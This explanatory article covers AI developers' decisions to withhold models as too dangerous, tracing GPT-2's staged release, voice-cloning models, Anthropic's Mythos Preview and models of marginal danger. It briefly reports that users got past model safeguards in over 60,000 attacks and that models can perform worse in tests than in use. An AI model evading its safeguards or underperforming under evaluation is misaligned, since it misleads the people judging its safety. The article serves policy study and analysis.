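# Withholding AI models as too dangerous, and whether developers' danger claims can be believed

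## What it means to withhold a model, and what a danger claim asserts

A developer withholds an AI model when it decides not to release a finished model, or to delay or restrict its release, and gives danger as the reason. A danger claim is the developer's public statement that the model could cause serious harm if released. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a program that writes text, in 2019. In 2023 and 2024, Meta and OpenAI withheld programs that imitate a person's voice. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits flaws in software.

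Critics answer that danger claims win publicity, keep competitors out or hide ordinary business reasons for withholding a model. Judging that dispute requires knowing what a developer is holding back and what it is claiming, and the headline phrase "too dangerous to release" makes neither clear.

### Models, weights and access

A model of this kind is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer runs the program on many examples, adjusting the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. OpenAI trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The trained weights are stored in a file that can be copied for almost nothing, although producing it costs hundreds of millions of dollars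 for the leading models, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

A developer can publish the file for anyone to download. The model then has open weights, and people with suitable computers can run it, alter it by further training and pass it on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names two consequences that matter a good deal for danger: the developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor what people do with the model.

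The other option is to keep the file on the developer's own machines and offer the model as a service. Users type into a website, or connect their own software through an API (application programming interface), and receive only the model's answers. The developer sees the requests and can block some of them, close an account, or switch the model off if something goes wrong.

There are many positions between these. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts systems into six levels, from fully closed, where nobody outside the company can use any part of the system, to fully open, where the training data and code are public too. A company can still use a fully closed model internally. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model, according to its *System Card* (2026).

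### Forms of withholding

The strictest form of withholding is permanent refusal, in which the developer says it will never release the model. Pure cases are hard to find because developers tend to leave open the option of releasing the model later. Meta, for example, said in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) that it was keeping its voice model and code private "at this time". Anthropic came closer to a flat refusal with Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that it did not plan to make the model generally available. But the same sentence names the safe deployment of "Mythos-class models at scale" as the eventual goal, so Anthropic was only postponing the release of similar models.

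Delaying a model means withholding it until a certain date or until a condition is met. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic set as a condition for general access very robust safeguards, which to its knowledge no developer had yet built. Outsiders can hold a company to a condition it has stated. In June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

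In a staged release, the developer puts a system out in steps and uses the time between them to look for harm. Solaiman and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe the intervals as time for analysing risks and benefits. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, releasing four versions over nine months, smallest first. Developers can also offer a model as a service before publishing its weights, or start with a few selected users before admitting more, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). Staging works only if the developer controls access to the model between steps. In 2022 Stability AI began by hosting its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers, but by Solaiman's account the weights leaked 12 days later.

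Gated access means that only users whom the developer has chosen or vetted can use the model. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes how OpenAI gave access to Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, to a small group of partners who had agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview a "gated research preview" on its *Project Glasswing* page, which lists eleven outside launch partners and mentions over 40 further organisations. Gating works best when the developer keeps the weights, since a vetted user who has downloaded them can pass them on. A developer may also gate only some of a model's functions. OpenAI was already using Voice Engine for ChatGPT's preset voices while it held back the function that copies a new voice.

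### Release with safeguards, and ordinary reasons for keeping a model back

Between GPT-2 and 2026, when a model worried its developers, they mostly released it with safeguards. A developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, watches for misuse and checks accounts. The technology news site The Decoder, in *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, recounts how this became standard practice, along with attack testing before launch and published safety reports. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, but added safeguards and released them. Company policies still reserved withholding for worse cases. Meta's framework, for example, bars the company from releasing a model that it rates as high risk.

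Withholding a model keeps the public from using it, while release with safeguards gives the public access and tries to block particular uses. Safeguards are less of a burden on everybody if they work, but they often fail against determined users. Bengio and colleagues cite one initiative that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks in which people got leading models to break their developers' rules. Safeguards are weaker still on open-weight models, because users can remove them with further training. Developers also combine the two approaches. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict high-risk security uses in their public models and offer less restricted versions only to vetted professionals.

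Developers often leave models unreleased for reasons other than danger. A model may not be good enough to sell, it may cost too much to run, or its release may reveal useful technical details to competitors. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse among the reasons for keeping components private. Whether a non-release counts as withholding depends on the reason the developer gives, which is sometimes unclear. Microsoft described its voice model VALL-E 2 as "purely a research project" with no current plans for a product or public access. This description appears under the heading "Ethics Statement", so readers could take it as caution or as a plain account of laboratory work. Solaiman found the same ambiguity across the industry. The more powerful language models from 2018 to 2022 tended to be closed, which could be because they posed greater risks or because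 large companies had built them.

### Four assertions in one claim

A danger claim sounds like a single statement. It is better to read it as four, each of which can be true or false separately:

1. **Capability:** the model can do X.
2. **Harm:** people using it to do X would cause serious harm.
3. **Added harm:** release would add to the harm that people can already do by other means.
4. **Remedy:** withholding is the right response.

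Each of these claims needs different evidence. Tests of the model can provide evidence of capability, although developers often make the weaker claim that their tests could not rule the capability out, which is more cautious but also much harder to refute. Evidence about harm has to come from outside the laboratory, because harm depends on who would want to do X and how well their targets can defend themselves. Showing added harm, or marginal danger, requires comparing the model with the other tools available. To justify withholding as the remedy, a developer has to show that it is better than the alternatives, including release with safeguards, after counting the loss to people who would have used the model well.

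A company can be right about what its model can do and the harm this causes, but wrong that releasing the model would add to that harm. Suppose a company trains a model that can imitate anyone's signature from a single sample. Sound tests show that the imitations fool bank clerks, and forged signatures cost people their savings. But two free programs already work equally well, and a million people have downloaded them. A forger who cannot get the company's model will use one of those, so withholding it will leave the number of forgeries about the same. Releasing the model would add to the harm if it were much cheaper to run or easier to use than the free programs, so the question is usually how much harm a release would add.

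Real announcements rarely give all four equal weight. In 2019 OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's writing to show the capability, and listed harms such as misleading news articles and impersonation. On added harm, it conceded that some other researchers could reproduce the work. On the remedy, it wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Shortening this to "too dangerous to release" makes OpenAI sound much surer than it was.

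A danger claim is also specific to the danger it names. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of what the model could do to software, and stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had not required the decision. It also judged that catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low even with general release, though with substantial uncertainty. Evidence about biological weapons would therefore neither support nor weaken Anthropic's claim about software.

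### Sincerity and truth

Much of the argument over danger claims is about whether developers believe them. That is a fair question, but it is separate from whether the claims are true.

Even a sincere, careful developer can be wrong about how dangerous its model is. Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release are a poor guide to what a model will do in use. Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, and some of these inflate scores by letting a model reach the right answer through a shortcut. Models can also perform worse in tests than elsewhere. An honest company may therefore greatly overestimate a danger or miss a real one. Even good tests cannot predict what criminals will choose to do with a model.

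A developer can have a lot to gain from calling its model dangerous and still be right. Willison, quoted in The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he still thought the security risks of Mythos Preview were credible.

When a developer's word is the only evidence for a danger claim, it deserves less trust if the developer profits from being believed. Motive matters much less once independent tests exist, because readers can look at those instead. Whether a company stood to gain or acted in good faith, its motive does not show whether the claim is true or whether a rival's product can already do what the withheld model can do.

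### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders often have to rely mostly on the developer's word. The developer holds the model, runs the tests and chooses which results to publish. It also knows what data went into training and what safety problems came up along the way. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this information stays private, partly for legitimate reasons such as security and protecting intellectual property.

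Release normally closes some of the gap, because many people can then try the model for themselves. Withholding a model as too dangerous therefore removes the easiest way to check whether it is, and few outsiders could afford to build their own copy of a leading model. They have to rely on the material that the developer selects. Solaiman warns that published examples from closed systems can be cherry-picked, as when a company shows only animals or human silhouettes from an image generator, which gives little idea of how the system depicts people.

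Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. After OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that the company had published only a bullet-point list of general risks, with no rigorous assessment that independent researchers could study. OpenAI had, however, released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview and gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations. This provided far more evidence, but Anthropic chose the testers, and other researchers could work only with public models.

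The developer's knowledge advantage is greatest on the model's capability and smaller on the rest of the claim. Security engineers may know better than any AI company how quickly organisations repair their software, and anyone can test rival tools already on sale. Solaiman argues that developers probably understand their own systems best, but that understanding the effects on society takes a range of expertise one organisation rarely has. Choosing a remedy involves weighing one group's safety against another's access, which private test results cannot settle. Outsiders can therefore examine a large part of a danger claim without access to the model.

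The main cases appear below in date order. The last differs from the others because the doubts come from staff, not a company announcement. It is reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources.

| Date | Developer and model | What the developer did | Danger or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | Staged release, complete in November 2019 | Deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
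| June 2023 | Meta, Voicebox | Refusal "at this time" | Misuse of generated speech |
| March 2024 | OpenAI, Voice Engine | Gated access for a few partners | Misuse of synthetic voices |
| 2024 | Microsoft, VALL-E 2 | No product or public access planned | "Purely a research project", in an ethics statement |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Gated access for cyber defence | Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities |
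| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Fable 5: release with safeguards; Mythos 5: gated access with some safeguards lifted | Hacking and sensitive biological capabilities |
| November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, unreleased models | Not yet released | Employees' fears that the models are too unsafe to release |

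## GPT-2 in 2019: a staged release and a forecast of harm that can be checked

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions. It withheld the full model, the training code and the training text, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". GPT-2 could continue almost any opening passage in a matching style, sometimes for a page or more. OpenAI said that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. Some samples described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

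The company warned that GPT-2 could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, automate abusive or fake social media posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Years have passed since then, so the warning about GPT-2 is the easiest danger claim to check against events.

OpenAI's post does not contain the words "too dangerous to release". The Independent attributed them to the company the next day, in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). OpenAI was partly responsible for the tone of the coverage, though. According to the EFF, the company let a few journalists use the full model before it published the research, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed.

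### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI gave no date for releasing the full model and promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again after six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, along with a plan to share the larger versions privately with outside partners. Solaiman and colleagues, the OpenAI staff and partners who wrote up the release, later wrote as if OpenAI had chosen a staged release from the start.

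| 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

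Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each version and how much human help that took. It also considered how soon others might publish something similar, what signs of use and misuse it could find, and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full model, and thought many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million one. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the full model.

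Neither happened. By November other developers had published larger language models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a full staged release. The last months of delay therefore did more to demonstrate the process than to prevent harm.

Four outside institutions studied the larger versions before the public had them. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a partner had to submit its manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission on safety grounds. These terms limited how independent the evidence was. However, some of the partners' findings were unwelcome, and after November anyone could repeat their work on the full model.

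### What the tests found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested how credible readers found GPT-2's writing. In their first study, they had the model continue a real New York Times article and picked the three or four most readable of 20 attempts by each version. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time, and those of the two larger versions about 75%. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine ones. Because the researchers chose the best attempts, these figures show what a propagandist could do with GPT-2 and a human editor.

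Their second study no longer used a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, although the full model produced more of the stories with top scores. Many readers complained that they could not follow the logic, but none suggested that the author was not human.

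OpenAI gave the small gap as a reason to release the full model, since the public already had a version that was almost as convincing. That argument is sensible for fake news, but it rests on the opening sentence of a single article, and the ratings do not measure how well GPT-2 would impersonate a particular person or write a phishing message.

Software could often recognise GPT-2's text, but text from larger versions was harder to detect. A simple detector based on words and word pairs was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. By November OpenAI had built a stronger detector from an existing language model, RoBERTa, and this detector was right about 95% of the time.

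OpenAI thought even this was too low for a detector working alone. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written and the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. It will flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags will be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. People can also make detection harder by training the model further on one kind of text. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its detection methods fell to 76%.

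Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They further trained separate copies on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writing, then generated about 50 passages from each. Using keywords and topic clusters, they found that the passages mostly kept to the intended ideology, with lapses such as an attack on Christianity from the white supremacist copy. A publicly available detector of machine-generated text missed most of the passages. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

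The Middlebury work showed that a group with some technical skill could build a propaganda generator, but it did not measure whether the propaganda would persuade anyone or whether extremists lacked people to write it.

OpenAI also looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no working code and no case of anyone carrying out a plan. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, and noted that the people involved showed little understanding of the technology. If they are right, the warning itself gave some people the idea of misusing the model.

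In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which fairly described what it could see. Forums are a reasonable place to look for amateurs and moderately skilled programmers, but a state propaganda agency has no need to plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out work by such groups, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

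### How quickly others rebuilt it

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights as its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained on eight graphics processors in a month, so he reasoned that it would take 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that. He expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months. His $50,000 figure was close to OpenAI's own training cost, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), put at about $43,000.

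By May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had a model of the same design and size, called Grover. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes how they trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles, which took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's AI chips. Grover could write an article from a headline. Paid readers gave human-written propaganda an average trustworthiness rating of 2.19 out of 3, and gave Grover's rewrites of it 2.42. The researchers also staged Grover's release, keeping the larger versions private at first.

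Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, needed much less money. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, reported spending about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, with Google supplying the main computing power free. He planned to publish his model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His copy had also turned out to be imperfect, though he worried in his *Addendum* that it could still save someone time in building a better one.

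Two master's students at Brown University did publish their replication, in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report that they adapted Grover's code and matched GPT-2's scores fairly closely on most of the tests they ran. Google again donated the computing, which they valued at about $50,000, and they stressed that neither student had worked on language models before. A model of GPT-2's full size was therefore public six months after the announcement, about three months before OpenAI released the original.

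Other groups had overcome the technical obstacle well before that. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet released a full-size version. The model probably stayed scarce over the summer because people who already had one chose not to release it. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since it had asked the field to think about such decisions, but such restraint lasts only until one group decides to release the model.

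Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that he suspected people had replicated GPT-2 partly to prove the company wrong, and that an ordinary release would have led to fewer replications. He may well be right, but this is a weak objection to the delay, because releasing the full model in February would have given it to everyone immediately, with no need to replicate it.

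### The dispute over the decision

Howard reported that academic researchers in the field had reacted mostly with hostility. They said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to create media hype. The first complaint was correct about the method, since GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier, but it was less fair about the results. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6, where lower is better. The previous record was 99, and humans score about 1 or 2. The second complaint could still be true, because a company can seek publicity for a real advance.

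Hugh Zhang argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing, because knowing about a technology protects people only from the deceptive kind. People who know about Photoshop, for example, are hard to fool with a doctored picture. He therefore thought the best defence against GPT-2 was to make its abilities as widely known as possible.

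This is a good argument for publicity, which OpenAI already had, but a weaker one for publishing the weights. Zhang, however, expected artists and hobbyists working with open code to reach people who would never read a research blog. He would accept a short delay if OpenAI set a release date.

Zhang also doubted that the model was as good as OpenAI's selected samples suggested, and he cited a page of unselected output as evidence. He added a correction after an OpenAI researcher pointed out that he had linked to the wrong page. The output on the right page was much closer in quality to the selected stories.

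Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people mostly use pictures to support what they are saying and text to say it. His main worry was fake grassroots support. Somebody had flooded a US regulator with bogus comments against net neutrality. Their near-identical wording showed they were fake, but a model like GPT-2 could make every comment different.

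Zelikman expected someone to put a copy online within a few months, and conceded that the governments and large companies he feared most could build their own. Howard also saw that a foreign power could easily find $100,000 for a disinformation campaign, while the small organisations that might study or resist it could not. He set out both sides and said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

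OpenAI had borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a researcher who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker and keeps quiet until the maker fixes it. The EFF called the analogy useless, because no maker could fix the public's readiness to believe fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. Howard also used a comparison to computer security, but to defend a delay. He wrote that releasing a powerful tool without notice would be like publishing a flaw before anybody could prepare. The EFF was right that there was nothing to fix, but people can still use a warning to prepare.

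The most testable objection was that secrecy hurt people building defenses against machine-generated text. Zellers and colleagues found that Grover identified its own articles with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best other detectors, so they argued that developers should release strong text generators. In *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

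Solaiman and colleagues found instead that RoBERTa, which is not designed to write text, was consistently better at spotting GPT-2's output than a GPT-2 model of similar size. Training a detector mainly requires plenty of examples, preferably from the largest version, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples per version in May. Most of the benefit to defenders was therefore available without the weights. But researchers need the weights to produce examples from copies that someone has trained further, as at Middlebury.

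The remaining argument for the staged release was its value as a precedent. Zelikman wanted AI researchers to practise on a case where mistakes would do little harm. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging was of little use for a model so easy to copy but could be useful to later projects. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, approved of the gradual release but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

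Other developers followed OpenAI's example in 2019. Besides Grover's makers, Hugging Face kept some of its language models private, and AI21 Labs released its text generator only in a size equivalent to versions of GPT-2 and Grover that were already public. The EFF had feared this, because it expected private laboratories to use safety as a reason to publish less. Supporters of OpenAI's decision had predicted the same effect but thought it would be good.

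### What the lack of visible misuse proves

It is tempting to reason that no great harm followed from GPT-2, so the warning was false. How far this holds depends on how likely people were to notice the harm. Let *p* be the probability that serious misuse is happening, as judged before anyone looks, and *d* the chance that observers would notice it. If they look and see nothing, and would not have raised a false alarm, the probability becomes:

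*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Someone who starts at 50% and expects observers to notice nine in ten cases should drop to about 9% after hearing of none. If observers would notice two in ten, the figure should drop only to about 44%.

For GPT-2, the lack of reported misuse is strong evidence against some harms but little evidence against others. Howard had told The Verge that people now had the technology to fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech". That would have been obvious, and GPT-2 did not cause it. But a few hundred fake comments from a government office would probably have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's finding in November 2019 was also limited because the company had not yet released the full model. Its monitoring mostly covered the smaller versions, along with whatever people had done with OpenGPT-2 since August.

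There is little evidence that the delay prevented harm. If it had, one would expect trouble soon after the full model became public, unless people had used the nine months to build defences. There is not much sign of either. OpenAI itself said the detectors were still too weak to work alone, and Clark wrote five years later that the predicted harms had mostly come from much better systems released long afterwards. The delay did give researchers time to measure how credible the model's text was and how well it could be detected, and it prompted discussion about publication.

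Misuse may also have gone unnoticed. The published evidence does not rule this out, and it is more plausible for skilled groups than for spammers. But it would do little to support the original warning, because misuse with no visible effect on elections, news or ordinary conversation falls well short of what people feared in 2019.

The best explanation is that the danger came mainly from later models. Clark judged that everything OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but later than the company had expected and, as of 2024, with less serious effects. The most disruptive use, churning out low-grade content to make money, was not on OpenAI's list. He thought the team had gone wrong by imagining what an organisation as skilled as OpenAI would do with the model. Few organisations are that skilled, and misuse became common only when simple websites let anyone use the technology.

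Clark was criticising his own work, which makes him more believable on this than a rival would be. But he was also using the episode to argue against strict AI regulation, and he gave impressions rather than counts of incidents. Among other things, he regretted that OpenAI had run experiments on fake news but had named impersonation as a danger without testing it.

If Clark is right, OpenAI named the kinds of harm correctly but misjudged when they would come and how bad they would be. The timing matters most for a decision about release. Keeping GPT-2 private could not stop people from misusing the better models that came later, or keep others from matching GPT-2 for long. By January 2026, according to Karpathy, anyone could spend about three hours and $73 to train a model that outscored GPT-2.

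## Marginal danger: what withholding changes when others can build the same thing

A developer that withholds a model controls only its own copy. Once two students had published OpenGPT-2, people could do harm with it whether or not OpenAI released the original. Marginal danger leaves that harm out of the account, because it is the difference between two forecasts:

marginal danger = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it withholds the model

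Both forecasts cover the same period and account for what people can do with other tools, such as the voice cloners already on sale when OpenAI withheld Voice Engine. Marginal danger can be large even for a mediocre model if it has no rivals, and it can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

### Assessing the added harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing what they call marginal risk. An assessor names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The next steps are to describe the risk that exists without the model and the defences already in place, and then to look for evidence that the model adds to the risk in spite of them. The assessor also considers how easily people could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions behind the answer.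 Kapoor and colleagues tried this on two threats from open-weight models:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated search tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools and pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on home computers |
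| Evidence of added risk | No known malicious use of open models | Vast numbers of images, and several incidents with identifiable victims |
| Ease of defence | Good, since defenders have better access to their own systems | Poor, since the models have spread too widely to withdraw |
| Main assumption | Better models will not tip the balance towards attackers | People will go on misusing models already released |
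| Added risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Older tools existed in both cases, but that alone doesn't settle how much danger a new model adds. Photoshop takes skill, while anyone can use an open model that somebody has adapted to depict a particular woman. The low rating for software flaws depended on an assumption about better models, and those models have since arrived, so the rating is a poor guide to Claude Mythos Preview, which came two years later.

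The answer also depends on the alternative, so a developer deciding between publishing weights and offering a monitored service should compare those two. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the service is safe, since users get past its safeguards too. They reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete as evidence of added risk, though not necessarily wrong. Their method is not a full rule for release decisions, because it leaves out the benefits of a release and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

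### Who can use what a developer publishes

After the argument over GPT-2, Shevlane and Dafoe took up the same problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and whether those attackers could use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a piece of research but could not have produced it, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A well-funded laboratory may need only the idea, whereas the weights matter most to people who could not afford to train the model.

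Defenders also need a fix that works and a way to spread it. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every customer automatically. But when, in 2003, a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices and hotels, the only complete remedy was to replace the systems, one building at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe thought misuse of AI would usually be hard to fix, as the locks were. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication does less for security in AI than in computer security.

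That reasoning applies better to GPT-2 and the voice cloners than to a model that finds software flaws. Early access is more useful to defenders when the flaws can be patched, but organisations may not install the patches before attackers have a similar model.

### A model of who withholding delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned these factors into mathematics. A laboratory has finished a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and chooses among four policies:

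- gated access
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release with safeguards
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions

When a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers can still steal its weights, train a copy on its answers or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are many separate organisations and software maintainers, often with little money.

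Under gated access, sophisticated attackers and excluded defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. Small models recognised some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, but that does not show they could find such flaws unaided. If attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *b*, their average waits are 1/*a* and 1/*b* years. The chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*at*) for attackers and e^(−*bt*) for defenders.

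Immediate release would end the wait for everybody. At time *t*, it therefore adds for each group the chance that the group would still have been waiting, multiplied by the model's usefulness to that group. This leads to the main result, that withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over excluded defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster (*a* > *b*).

Commey's illustrative values are *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.70, which mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding:

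- Attackers still lack a substitute with probability e^(−0.95), or 39%.
- Defenders still lack one with probability e^(−0.70), or 50%.
- With usefulness set at 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders, release would add 1.10 × 0.39 = 0.43 to the attackers' expected capability and 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.47 to the defenders'.

Releasing a model can help defenders slightly more than it helps spies and organised criminals, so withholding it can hurt defenders slightly more. But release can help opportunistic amateurs most of all, because they have almost no other way to get such a model and would gain nearly all of its usefulness.

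The comparison between defenders and sophisticated attackers also reverses easily. If the model is equally useful to both, but attackers find substitutes slowly (*a* = 0.2) and defenders find them quickly (*b* = 1.5), release adds 0.82 to the attackers' capability and 0.22 to the defenders'. Attackers can also gain more even if they find substitutes faster, provided the model is several times as useful for attack as for defence.

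Commey ranks the policies by adding up the benefits of access over time, then subtracting the harm and a one-off penalty for releasing weights, because nobody can recall them. Harm grows with the gap between what attackers and defenders can do. Coverage matters because extra defenders look after software that a few selected partners would never reach. In the baseline, gated access achieves 18% of open release's coverage, and early access for selected defenders achieves 48%.

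In a simplified version of the model, the faster attackers find substitutes, the stronger the case for release. If they find them fast enough, release may be better than gated access. But with enough opportunistic misuse, or a large enough irreversible loss, release is worse however quickly sophisticated attackers catch up. Even if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, gated access can still be justified if the amateur misuse and irreversible losses it avoids outweigh what defenders lose.

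Early access for defenders helps only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of *m* per year and the early-access period lasts *w* years, the probability of this is:

*m*/(*m* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *a*)*w*))

If defenders take two years on average (*m* = 0.5) and attackers take three months (*a* = 4), a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time. Lengthening it hardly helps, because attackers have usually caught up by the end of that year.

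With the baseline values, the best policy was early access for 1.72 years followed by release, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Gated access came third. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, gated access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, since they depend on the ranges Commey chose, and a wider set of ranges put gated access almost level with safeguarded release. Gated access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Changing the speed of sophisticated attackers moved its share much less, from 25.3% at the slowest to 12.9% at the fastest. In this model, the number of amateurs waiting for an easy tool matters more than what states and rival companies can build, which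 is what arguments about withholding tend to focus on.

None of the model's inputs were measured, so it cannot show that any particular company should release anything. It also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but a new open-weight model becomes available to both on the same day. One side may still be able to use it sooner than the other. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which a state agency could obtain but a small hospital could not.

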